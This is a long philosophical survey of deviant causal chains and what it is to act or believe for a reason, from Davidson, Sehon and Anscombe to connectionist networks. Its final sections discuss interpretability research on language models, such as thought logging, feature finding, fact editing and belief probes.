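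The wider pattern is useful because we can understand how a glass breaks without the idea of action. But the comparison does not provide a criterion for hard cases, such as Peacocke's patient, whose arm the neurophysiologist moves for her. Whether people say the movement manifests her disposition to do what she intends will depend on whether they think she raises her arm.

The account also has to specify which disposition is required, because the nervous climber manifests one too, a tendency to lose his grip when upset. Blake-Turner suggests a disposition to treat the consideration as counting in favour of the action. In his example, Diana has drafted a scathing email but does not intend to send it. The thought of how good sending it would feel makes her finger tremble on the mouse, which sends the email. Her click manifests her excitement, but she has not treated the pleasure of sending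 the email as a reason to click.

Blake-Turner notes that this answer may also make causes unnecessary. Someone takes an umbrella because it suits her outfit, although it is also raining. If taking it manifests her disposition to treat the match with her outfit as a reason, that may be enough to identify her reason, whether or not the match is a cause. Dispositions could then help Davidson's opponents meet his challenge.

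### Deviant dispositions

Turri excludes Wilt's belief about the Patriots because it came from a random quirk. But the malfunction could be permanent, so that Wilt forms this belief whenever he notices wilted lettuce. His belief would then manifest a stable disposition to form a belief in certain circumstances, which is all Turri means by a cognitive trait, yet Wilt would still not be reasoning from the lettuce.

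Lord and Sylvan raise the same problem in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, using the example of a brain lesion that makes someone believe one thing whenever she believes another. Turri could accept that such people believe for a reason, since he says Sylvia's presence might be a man's reason if the man really were disposed to trust it as a sign of pain. But that man takes her presence to indicate pain, however foolishly, whereas the lesion simply produces the second belief.

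Titus and Carter think the missing element is the person's own sensitivity to how the contents of her beliefs bear on one another. Their example is less convincing than this diagnosis. A woman takes a drug because she believes it will make her a committed runner. The drug makes her believe that running is the most important pastime for her health, and directs her focus and determination towards running. They say she manifests her traits without basing the new belief on the old one. But focus and determination are not habits of forming beliefs, so Turri need not count them among the relevant traits.

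Lord and Sylvan respond to the lesion example by requiring a competence, not just any disposition. The competence may be only an ability to follow some rule of reasoning, even a bad one. Broome similarly describes reasoning as following a rule to get from the contents of some attitudes to a new attitude, and he thinks this excludes deviance. Wilt's thoughts conform to a rule that leads from lettuce to football, but he does not follow it. This seems right, but it relies on the difference between following a rule and conforming to it, which is very close to the difference we wanted to explain. Lord and Sylvan accept this limitation and treat competence as a basic notion in the theory of knowledge.

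### Good reasons by luck

Lord and Sylvan's main argument is that believing for a good reason takes more than believing for a reason that happens to be good. They rely on cases like Sam's. Sam knows that if Terry took the bus to work, Terry's car is in the driveway. He sees the car there and infers that Terry took the bus. This inference is a fallacy, because it treats "if A then B" and "B" as if they proved "A". Sam would draw the same conclusion on a Wednesday, when Terry shares a lift and the car is poor evidence that he took the bus. Today is Tuesday, so Sam's reason happens to be good.

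They conclude that believing for a good reason is "prime", meaning that it cannot be analysed into parts that could hold independently. Someone believes for a good reason only if her belief depends on the reason's being good. More exactly, her belief must be sustained by a competence to revise it if the reason stops being good enough.

Cunningham, in *Is Believing for a Normative Reason a Composite Condition?*, replies that one can keep the independent parts and add a condition that any principle the person reasons by must be correct. Sam fails this condition. Cunningham also rejects the view of independent parts, but for a different reason. He thinks one way of believing for a reason is possible only when the person knows the relevant fact.

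Blake-Turner extends Lord and Sylvan's argument to action with the example of Geri, who cuts a blue wire to defuse a bomb. The wire's colour is a good reason to cut it, because cutting the blue wire defuses this type of bomb, but Geri believes that cutting any blue wire defuses any bomb. A further condition against false beliefs would exclude her case. Blake-Turner doubts that adding conditions will ever exclude every lucky case unless they require what the person does to depend on the reason's being good. The repeated need for new conditions supports this doubt, though it does not prove that no list of conditions could succeed.

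Lord and Sylvan themselves stress that basing on good reasons may be analysable even if it is prime. The argument also does not show that believing for a reason of any kind, good or bad, is irreducible. Their character Freddie predicts a temperature of 48 degrees for 12 April because 12 times 4 is 48. His reason is crazy, but he still believes for a reason, which the man with the tea does not. The stronger obstacle to a reduction is that Lord and Sylvan leave competence undefined but need the notion for bad reasoning as well as good.

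### Treating something as a reason without deliberating

Lord and Sylvan deny that believing for a reason requires conscious thought about reasons, even if it involves treating something as a reason, because bright young children can reason without having the concept of a reason. Turri gives the example of a shepherd who judges from the look of the sky that a storm is coming, but could describe that look only by pointing to it.

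Requiring a further belief about reasons at every step also leads to a regress. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The Tortoise then asks for another premise about that one, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner must move from premises to conclusion without adding another premise.

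Blake-Turner mentions two signs that a person treats a consideration as a reason. The person tends to cite it when asked, and tends to change course when she learns that it is false or does not support what she is doing. A toddler may show only the second sign. She thinks there are biscuits in a tin because it rattles, and stops thinking so when she sees it is full of buttons.

Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, describes a harder case, in which subliminal messages lead people in a bar to believe that it sells hot pretzels. He suggests that those who respond reliably to such messages may know that the bar sells them, and so may base their belief on a message they are unaware of. But if they learned that pranksters were broadcasting false messages in bars, they would not realize that this affected their own belief. The shepherd does not deliberate either, but he would stop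 expecting a storm if he learned that the dark cloud was smoke.

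## The body moved by Martians: explanation by goals instead of causes

Most of the proposals so far are attempts to specify the right kind of causal link between a reason and what someone does or believes. George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon think this is a mistake because there is no such link to specify. On their view, we explain an action by saying what the agent was doing it for, and such explanations do not reduce to causal ones. If the nervous climber was not opening his hand in order to be rid of the weight, he did not act for that reason, whatever caused his hand to open.

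### Doing one thing in order to do another

"Joan went to the kitchen because she wanted a glass of wine" sounds like a claim about a cause. In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland says Sehon would rephrase it as "Joan went to the kitchen in order to satisfy her desire for wine." The rephrased sentence refers to a future state that Joan was aiming at, not an earlier state that caused her to go. The future state need not come about, since the bottle may be empty.

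Wilson built an account of intentional action on the same phrase. *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism* states it as a formula:

*Someone does something intentionally if and only if there is something she does it in order to do.*

Davidson could accept this formula and then analyse "in order to" in causal terms. Mele has proposed such an analysis. As Löhrer states it, Joan went to the kitchen in order to get wine if and only if her desire for wine, and her belief that going there would satisfy it, caused her to go. Without some further restriction, this analysis again faces the problem of the nervous climber, whose desire and belief also caused what he did. Wilson and Sehon reject any such analysis, so they need another way to tell which goal an action had.

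### How to find the goal

Sehon starts from two principles. Agents act in ways that suit their goals, and their goals are of value, given their circumstances, what they know and their other mental states. Someone who wants to explain a piece of behaviour can turn these principles into rules:

*(1) Look for a goal that the behaviour would be the best way to achieve.*

*(2) Look for the most valuable goal at which the behaviour could be directed.*

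Sehon adapted the idea from Davidson, who thought we can interpret other people only by assuming that they are largely rational. But the rules go wrong if we apply them to one act at a time. In an example of Sehon's that Löhrer retells, a man connects his new car battery in a way that burns out the cables. This is a very effective way to ruin the cables, but nothing else he does suggests that he wanted to ruin them. Sehon therefore adds a principle of simplicity. We should not interpret one act as rational if doing so complicates our view of the person or makes him less rational overall.

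Löhrer has a similar case in which Sally presses the cancel key and deletes a philosophy paper that she has to submit immediately. Pressing the key is the best way to delete the file, and deleting it may even be the most valuable thing she can achieve by pressing that key. But the paper matters to her and she isn't rash, so her action makes more sense if she thought the key would save the file.

The two principles also limit what counts as an agent. According to Stoutland, Sehon thinks a heat-seeking missile and a wasp only appear to have goals, because we can explain their behaviour fully in causal terms. A cat is different because its behaviour is rich enough for us to say that some things, such as food or being let outside, have value from its point of view.

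The climber is a harder case than Sally because he wanted the result. Opening his hand was an ideal way to be rid of the weight, and he had a great deal to gain from being rid of it, so both rules suggest that he let go for that purpose. But Sehon also considers what the agent would have done in other circumstances. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the condition is that if the goal had required some other behaviour, then other things being equal, the agent would have done that instead. If the climber could have got rid of the weight only by cutting the rope with a knife, his nerves would not have made him do so.

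Sehon's account gives the right verdict by nearly the same test as the sensitivity conditions, but he uses the test differently. A causal theorist who defines the right causal route by its sensitivity has to say how much sensitivity is enough, and one good counterexample refutes the definition. Sehon treats what the climber would have done in other circumstances as evidence of what the climber was aiming at, which we can weigh against other evidence. This makes his account harder to refute, but less helpful with a climber who had begun to open his fingers on purpose when he lost his nerve. The evidence about that climber is mixed, and Sehon has no definition to settle the case.

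### Which reason took him to the café

Sehon and Löhrer also answer Davidson's Challenge with counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a man who goes to a café wants to meet his friends there and also wants to get out of his office. Löhrer points out that the two explanations support different counterfactuals. If he went to get out of the office, a walk or even a few minutes in the corridor would have done as well. If he went to meet his friends, he probably would not have gone if he had known they were not there, and he would have gone to the cinema if they had been waiting there instead.

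The same approach seems to work for Mele's own example of the challenge. Al has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning. It suits his schedule, and it would let him get back at the neighbour who recently woke him at dawn with her mower. He acts on only one of them. We can ask whether he would have mowed if the neighbour had been away, or if another morning had been just as convenient.

Two goals might pass every such test equally well even though the agent acted for only one. Löhrer thinks such cases are extremely rare and no easier for a causal theorist, who cannot observe the chain from Al's brain states to his mowing and so must ask the same questions about what Al would have done. This is a fair reply about how we find out someone's reason, but Davidson also wanted to know what makes one reason rather than the other the reason Al acted on.

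The answer also applies only to reasons that are goals. Stoutland waves to a friend across the street because the friend waved first, and he swims in the morning because he enjoys it. He is not trying to bring about anything further in either case. Sehon could say that the goal of the wave is to return a greeting, but Stoutland replies that this only describes his arm movement as a wave, without explaining why he waved. If he had been waving down a taxi, the goal would also have explained why he waved. The objection seems right about the wave, but it weakens Sehon's treatment of deviance less, because even a description of what someone is doing distinguishes a person who waves from one whose arm jerks.

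### Norm and the ladder

Sehon's benevolent Martians look after the goals of Norm, a man who comes from an objection by Mele. In Mele's story, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind to find out what he intends, then paralyse him and send electrical jolts to his muscles and joints so that his body climbs the ladder. If they see any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control.

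Climbing suits Norm's goal, and he values the goal. If the hat had been in the cellar, he would have intended to go there, and the Martians would have walked him down the stairs. Yet it seems he is not climbing the ladder, because the Martians are moving his body. If so, Norm's behaviour can fit his goal in every way Sehon requires without being an action.

Sehon replies that Norm is acting. Suppose Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger on the trigger. Sehon says we would hold Norm fully responsible, and he takes this as evidence that Norm acted. The reviewer answers that we would hold Norm responsible for squeezing the trigger only if we already believed that he squeezed it. We might also blame Norm just for deciding to kill and being about to do it, which could explain Sehon's reaction even if Norm did not act.

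Sehon's other argument is about Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors put one device in her finger and another in her brain, which detects when she is about to move the finger. A computer then makes the finger move just as she planned. Sehon says we would treat these movements like any of her other actions. The reviewer disagrees and describes Jaya, whose whole body depends on such a system. The reviewer thinks that when Jaya's hand goes up, roughly speaking, the computer raises it.

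The reviewer's verdict on Jaya is hard to accept because it would mean that she could never do anything with her body, however well the system worked. But Jane's case does not settle Norm's, because her computer carries out her intentions automatically, whereas the Martians find out what Norm intends and then decide to produce it. Peacocke's neurophysiologist also made such a decision, while the assistant only held the wires together.

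The reviewer also proposed a version in which the Martians start moving Norm's body before he has any desire or intention to climb. Sehon grants that Norm is not acting in this case, but he denies that fetching his hat fits as the goal of the movement. Norm would be amazed to find himself on a ladder, and that goal makes no sense of his amazement. The reviewer replies that our own actions can surprise us. For example, while deep in thought about Norm, the reviewer is amazed to find himself by the stove, even though the smell of his wife's cookies explains what he came for.

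In a third version, Norm already wants to climb the ladder but also wants to clean the garage, and the Martians send him up the ladder just before he would have decided to go. Now he has the goal, and climbing serves it. The reviewer thinks Sehon must say that Norm acts, and asks how merely adding a desire could turn a movement the Martians produce into something Norm does. Sehon could answer that this Norm would be amazed too, since he had not yet decided to climb. That would explain why the third version differs from the first. But it makes Norm's decision crucial, and a causal theorist will say that the decision is crucial because actions come from decisions.

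Mele rejected Sehon's replies and maintained in 2019 that the counterexample succeeds. A defender of explanation by goals could concede this and make a weaker claim. We cannot explain an action without its purpose, on this view, but outside interference can stop behaviour that fits a purpose from being an action. The defender would then have to say which kinds of interference do this, and the answer will presumably mention causes. Still, Norm's case gives no advantage to causal theories, because Norm is in much the same position as Peacocke's patient, whom causal theorists could exclude only by adding a clause about other people's intentions.

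### What makes the counterfactuals true

Mele also asked what makes the counterfactuals true. Suppose the man at the café would have gone to the cinema if his friends had been there. Some fact about the actual situation must make this true. A causal theorist can point to the man's desire to see his friends, which is producing his behaviour. Löhrer suspects that this objection only repeats the demand for a causal explanation.

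Sehon answers that the counterfactuals are "grounded in the teleological facts", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The man would have gone to the cinema because he was actually directing his behaviour at meeting his friends, and no more basic fact makes that so. According to Stoutland, Sehon grants that, other things being equal, a theory that derived the principles of rational behaviour from physical science would be better than one that, like his, leaves them as brute facts.

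The reviewer tests the answer with Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose he would have turned it up even if his wife had been out shopping. This would be true if he was trying to scare the cat, but also if he was trying to annoy his wife and would have tried to scare the cat only in her absence. The counterfactual suggests the first goal but does not settle which one he had. Defining causes by what would have happened without them leads to the same difficulty when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. A causal theorist will say that one of Joe's desires actually caused him to turn up the radio, and Sehon will say that Joe was actually aiming at one of the two results, but neither can tell which one from the counterfactual.

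Löhrer concludes that the two sides are at a stalemate. If a causal theorist says that a causal fact makes one explanation true, Sehon can say that a teleological fact does, and neither can claim an advantage without independent evidence. Löhrer had reached the same conclusion ten years earlier on different grounds. Causal theorists had no causal account of what deviance is, but explanation by goals also had trouble with actions that go off course.

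Secondary deviance is a problem for explanation by goals. Davidson's killer fired in order to kill his victim, whom the pigs then trampled to death. His goal explains the shot, but it doesn't settle whether he killed the man intentionally. Löhrer considered requiring a standard way of doing each thing, against which we could judge whether an unusual route was a roundabout version of it or something else. He thought this might work for making things by a set procedure. It fits a walk to a café less well, and he admitted that it idealizes how people's means relate to their ends.

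Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, tries to settle the dispute in favour of causes. He accepts that Davidson's opponents have met the original challenge, and that appealing to basic facts about goals is not the only way to do so. Carl Ginet, for example, says that the reason for an action depends on an intention that accompanies it. Suppose Amelie has reasons to visit both Carol and Steve in Chicago. If she travels there intending to meet Carol by doing so, then Carol is her reason for going, whether or not that intention caused the trip. Capraru's new challenge is to explain why people so often do what they have reason to do. We would expect this if reasons tend to cause the actions they support, but otherwise it looks like a huge coincidence.

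Wilson had called it a fundamental fact about agency that people will not try to do something unless they believe it might promote some objective they have. Sehon could add that a creature whose behaviour hardly ever suited its goals would not have goals at all, so a match between the two is part of being an agent. This explains why all agents are fairly rational, but not why there are any agents, or why we can predict from what Amelie wants today that she will be on the train tomorrow. Capraru's argument is good, but it is primarily an argument for what he calls basic causalism, the claim that reasons cause actions, which Wilson suggested might be true. Capraru also gives a version of the argument for the further claim that causation is what makes a reason the one someone acted on, but he leaves aside which causal routes are the right ones.

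### Practical knowledge as the form of an action

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) inspired another alternative. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, introduces it with the example of an arm going up as the signal for an assassination. The same movement could have been a stretch, a vote or an attempt to hail a taxi. If the setting allows all of these, the movement must be a signal because of something about how the agent understands what he is doing.

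Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. If a man is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he may say that he is pumping water. If he is asked why he is pumping, he may say that he is filling the cistern. His answers show how he sees each step as part of a larger action. If he says instead, "I was not aware I was doing that," he was not doing it intentionally, at least under that description. Anscombe called the knowledge expressed in the first two answers practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands".

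Some of Anscombe's followers take "cause" here to mean what Aristotelians call a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A builder is the efficient cause of a house because he brings it about. The arrangement of the bricks is the formal cause because it makes them a house instead of a heap. On this reading, practical knowledge makes a series of movements one action with a purpose. Anscombe never used the term "formal cause" for her view, but Paul finds it useful for understanding how others have developed it.

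Paul credits David Horst with observing that philosophers treat deviance as a reason to prefer views of this kind. In a causal theory, an intention has a power to produce behaviour and a content that specifies what is to happen. Because these are separate, the intention can accidentally produce exactly what its content describes. Anscombe's followers deny that they are separate. If an agent's thought of what she is doing is also what makes it that action, nothing can match the thought by luck. Mele's philosopher, who meant to distract his commentator by knocking over a glass, did not know the jerk of his hand as a step in distracting her. On this view, the spasm that knocked over the glass and made her lose her place was not an action at all.

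### The two gardeners

Paul argues that this view has its own deviance problem, using an example from Anscombe. Two gardeners are pumping water into the cistern of a house where a gang of evil politicians lives. They make the same movements, and both know that the water is poisoned and that the people in the house will drink it. The Murderous Gardener pumps to kill them and bring about a change of government. The Indifferent Gardener says, "I didn't care about that; I just wanted to earn my pay."

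The Murderous Gardener aims to poison the people inside, while the Indifferent Gardener foresees the poisoning as a side effect. Both know, without watching themselves, that they are poisoning the people by filling the cistern. If a person does intentionally whatever he knows in this way that he is doing, the Indifferent Gardener also poisons them intentionally. Paul calls this deviant formal causation, because the Indifferent Gardener's knowledge gives his action a form that it should not have.

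One reply is that the two men reason differently. The Murderous Gardener reaches the poisoning while working out how to change the government, whereas the Indifferent Gardener works out how to earn his pay and only infers the poisoning afterwards. Paul answers that the Indifferent Gardener knew about the poison all along and decided to pump anyway. He could even give a reason for the poisoning, namely that he has to fill the cistern and this is the only water there is. Saying that the poisoning was never one of his means assumes the distinction that the reply was meant to explain.

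Another reply is to accept the result and hold, as Henry Sidgwick did, that people intend everything they foresee. Paul grants that the Indifferent Gardener has accepted the poisoning, but she thinks we need the distinction between aims and side effects to judge what people do. We also cannot draw that distinction from people's desires. A reluctant sadist might enjoy his employers' deaths and still be resolved to do nothing extra to bring them about. And someone who bombs civilians to terrify the enemy needs them only to seem dead until the war is over, so going by his desires, their actual deaths would be a side effect.

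Paul's own solution is causal. She takes an intention to be a commitment to bringing something about, which is different from a belief that it will happen. If the people in the house switch to bottled water, the Murderous Gardener will look for another way to poison them, while the Indifferent Gardener will carry on pumping. If the pump breaks, both will try to fill the cistern some other way. Sehon uses counterfactuals like these to identify goals, but Paul holds that a commitment causes the behavior they describe.

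An Anscombean could object that the Indifferent Gardener is nothing like the nervous climber. The gardener is acting and knows it, and the only question is which of the known results he intends. Paul admits that she is stretching the word "deviant". The gardener cases still show that practical knowledge, as she describes it, covers more than people intend, though she allows that a more sophisticated account of its structure might do better. Her own theory does not solve the original problem either, since a climber's hand could shake at the thought of what he has committed himself to. She concludes that "deviance plagues us all", and she finds some of the proposed solutions promising but thinks none has won general acceptance.

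### Being guided by a reason

The Anscombean treatment of the climber may not be secure either. Suppose he has decided to let go and thinks "I am letting go" just as nervousness loosens his grip. His thought seems to fit what is happening, and he did not form it by watching his fingers. Anscombe's followers would say that this is not practical knowledge, because his thought is not the cause of what it understands. But then they have to explain what is missing. Paul similarly objects that most intentional actions require a body to move, and that calling practical knowledge a formal cause does not explain how thinking moves it.

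Some philosophers have concluded that deviance raises two separate problems. The first arises only for theories that try to define intentional action in terms of causes. The second, which they think arises for every theory of action, is to explain how the agent herself is guided by her reasons. Sehon's theory seems to face this second problem too. Even if it is a basic fact that Joan went to the kitchen in order to get wine, that fact doesn't explain how her grasp of the goal led her to turn left at the stairs.

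One proposed remedy is that acting has a constitutive aim, which a person must have to be acting at all. In chess, to take a rough model, someone who moves the pieces with no thought of winning, losing or drawing is not really playing, so we do not have to explain how that aim gets added to a player's moves. If following one's reasons is part of acting in the same way, there may be no step between the reasons and the action where an accident could intervene. But a chess player can have the aim throughout a game and still knock her bishop onto the winning square with a nervous hand. The remedy works only if it also explains why her aim did not guide that move.

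## The network that stores sixteen sentences in the same weights

Most accounts of deviance assume that we can separate the mental state that caused the behaviour from the rest of the person's mind. On this view, the climber's wish to be rid of the weight opens his hand, and his other wishes and beliefs play no part. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used a very small neural network to challenge this assumption. They argued that if human memory works like their network, no separate state causes the behaviour, so we cannot ask whether one caused it in the right way.

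### The detective's two beliefs

The challenge is aimed at a view that Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity and attribute to everyday psychology:

*Beliefs, desires and similar states are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help to cause other such states and, eventually, behaviour.*

"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one of these states while the rest stay much as they were. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also means that one belief can have an effect on some occasion while another has none.

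Their main example is Inspector Clouseau, the film detective. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. In everyday psychology, we assume there is usually a fact about which of these he relied on. Davidson's Challenge relies on the same assumption about Larry's two reasons for going to the barber.

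Older models of memory fit this assumption. In one kind, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one proposition's node without changing the others, and can check which nodes a search passed through to reach an answer.

### How the network stores its sentences

Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a fixed number called a bias, and turns the total into an activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. The network therefore has 68 weights and 5 biases, and these 73 numbers store everything it has learned.

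Ramsey and colleagues coded each sentence as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. These are some of the codes:

| Sentence | Animal | What it has | Correct answer | Used to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True | A and B |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True | A and B |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | True | A and B |
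| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | False | A and B |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | True | B only |

They trained the network by backpropagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and repeatedly adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

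No part of Network A stores only the information that dogs have fur. All three animal codes begin with 11, for example, so the eight weights from the first two inputs affect the answer to every sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence helped cause an answer.

The network may have answered "true" to "Cats have legs" because it had learned that dogs have legs, or because it had learned that cats have paws. This resembles the question about Clouseau, but here nothing seems to settle which it was, because both sentences helped to shape the same weights, and all of those weights stay in place whatever the input.

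Network B learned the same sixteen sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a model with separate nodes, the added sentence would mean one extra node. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds neatly to that sentence. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, yet according to Ramsey and colleagues, they share no feature describable in the theory of such networks that makes this so.

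They admit that a network might store sentences separately in a way nobody has noticed, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. Their own coding comes close to an example. The ninth and tenth inputs are 0 in all of the first sixteen sentences and 1 only in the seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Someone could set the eight weights leading from those inputs to zero without changing Network B's answers to the first sixteen. If its answer to the seventeenth changed, that would be much like Henry forgetting one thing. The answer might not change, because the rest of the code resembles "Fish have fins". This is only an accident of the coding, but it shows that sharing most weights does not by itself make a piece of information inseparable from the rest.

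### Giving up beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that beliefs do not exist if the best models of human memory spread information across the whole network, contain no hidden units that stand for particular things, and describe thinking itself, not just the brain processes underneath it. Beliefs would then, they say, be like phlogiston, the nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether the best models will be like this. If the models are, deviance is no longer a problem about beliefs and desires, because there are no beliefs or desires to cause anything.

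Stich soon came to doubt that this conclusion follows. A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as ancient astronomy was about the planets. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich argues that when a theory is seriously mistaken, there is often no fact about whether its terms refer to anything. "There are no beliefs" might then be neither true nor false. His doubt still leaves us without an answer about whether Clouseau's belief about the train played a causal role, since that does not depend on whether we keep the word "belief".

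### Causes that are not separate parts

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) accepts that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate causes but denies that they must be realized by separate parts of a network. Something spread over many units can still have effects. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which can cause the disease even if biochemistry would not single out the gene's chemical structure as a unit.

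Egan's comparison with genes is a good reply to anyone who thinks a cause must be in one place. It implies that the cause of a neural network's output need not be a single unit. But different genes occupy different stretches of DNA, so biologists can alter one without altering another. The two sentences about legs and paws are stored in the same weights, and the comparison does not explain how one could be active without the other.

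Andy Clark tried to identify the active belief without locating it. According to Stich, Clark holds that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich replies that this test can fail when there is a backup cause. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train but would otherwise have remembered that the hotel was closed, Clark's test wrongly rules out the belief about the train as a cause. Similarly, if an output stays the same when someone removes a feature, that feature may still have caused the output when it was present, because another feature may have produced the same output after the removal.

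Scott Sehon drew a different lesson from the network in 1998. He agreed that if certain models of this kind are correct, mental states are not separate causes of behaviour. But he denied that we assume these models are false when we ordinarily explain what people do. He concluded that such explanations do not commit us to separate causes, and so do not commit us to a causal account of action either.

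The first of these conclusions is plausible. If scientists announced that memory works like Network A, people would still say that Larry went to the barber for a haircut. But they would probably also still think that wanting a haircut made him go, and accept that they had been wrong about how wants are stored. Egan's position allows for this, so the step from "no separate causes" to "no causal account" needs more support. If Sehon is right, finding the feature that caused an output would explain how the output came about without identifying a reason for it, and failing to find such a feature would not show that there was no reason.

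### Looking in the activations

Several critics suggested looking for beliefs in the network's activations instead. Each sentence given to Network A, such as "Dogs have fur", produces a different pattern of activation in its four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activations. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but hardly ever think about it. The belief also cannot be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the same weights underlie all of these dispositions and we cannot separate one from another.

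These replies are convincing about beliefs that someone is not using, but they matter less for acting on a reason, which concerns what is active on a particular occasion. Egan suggests that beliefs active on an occasion may correspond to activations, and that lasting beliefs may be explained differently, in terms of weights and learning.

Ramsey and colleagues also point out that a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, but one pattern can contain several features. In the earlier example of a layer with two activations, where the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for French, suppose that (0.8, −0.6) stands for the text being a question. Activations of (7, 1) then give 4.2 + 0.8 = 5 for French and 5.6 − 0.6 = 5 for a question. Subtracting (3, 4) reduces the value for French to 0 but leaves the value for a question at 5. We can therefore remove one feature without affecting the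 other, even though both use the same two activations.

This works perfectly only because the two directions are at right angles. Two activations allow only two such directions, so a third feature would have to overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose the third feature's direction is (1, 0). Removing French would then reduce that feature's strength from 7 to 4. Real networks seem to have many more features than activations, so some overlap is normal and features are only partly separate.

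In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) claim to have a concrete counterexample to the original argument, a network in which representations share nodes and connections without all being active together. Ramsey replied that no part of their model both acts separately and is truly distributed. One could raise the same objection about French and questions, since each has its own direction. But if having its own direction is enough to make a feature local, a network can spread information across all its units and still have separate causes.

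### From features to reasons

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies a similar distinction to current AI systems. He locates active attitudes in activations and inactive ones in weights, using "attitude" broadly enough to cover the goals and models of systems that may have no minds. He proposes a long-term project of "thought logging", recording a system's attitudes over time. An entry might show that a system has the goal of winning at chess, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it makes a certain move, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move.

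Existing methods fall well short of this. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, to find a feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers points out that such features mostly correspond to concepts, and that concepts are not enough. If features for killing and for humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either might be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. So we usually can't work out the reason for an output from the feature that produced it, even if that feature was certainly the cause.

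Chalmers also imagines "reason logging", which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second. We could use such a log to answer the question about Clouseau. But it would also list seeing Sylvia as the reason Plantinga's tea drinker believes that his leg hurts, because seeing her played a substantial role in forming that belief. The log would identify which state was the cause, but not whether it was the right kind of cause.

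Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for separate causes in how a network handles many inputs, an idea that comes from the philosopher Martin Davies. For Davies, a network has tacit knowledge of a fact if one internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", is responsible for its answers to all the questions that depend on that fact. A network that had only memorized its answers would have a separate process for each question. Davies also required inputs with similar meanings to share an identical internal property. He thought distributed networks could not meet this condition, because even "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that in language models, similar inputs need only have nearby patterns, provided the network then processes them in the same way.

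Budding's evidence is a study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. After they changed the stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the model usually answered reworded questions consistently with the new location, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. This looks like changing one belief and leaving the rest alone, which Ramsey and colleagues thought such networks would not allow.

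The separation is imperfect. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings or affected unrelated answers, and Chalmers notes that asking for the name of a tower in Rome did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored. Budding suggests that one common factor may be spread over several layers. If so, a feature that affects one answer to one question may be only a fragment of the cause. To show that it is more, researchers would have to test it on other questions about the same fact.

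### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal evidence can show which attitude a feature corresponds to. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a probe, a small separate network, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information correlated with truth. But that information might be about what experts widely believe, which nearly always matches the truth in the test sentences.

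Even a feature that tracked truth might not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true, whether or not one believes it. For example, a nurse who thinks a patient probably isn't allergic to penicillin may still treat him as allergic, because a mistake could kill him. Beliefs respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on the stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that to tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does. Current probes are too coarse to make the distinction.

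They compare this to research on electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Scientists first studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. Later, they watched the fish hunt and realized that prey produces much narrower signals, which led them to discover a mechanism that filters such signals. Friedman and Duede likewise want observations of what language models do in varied conversations to guide the search for mechanisms.

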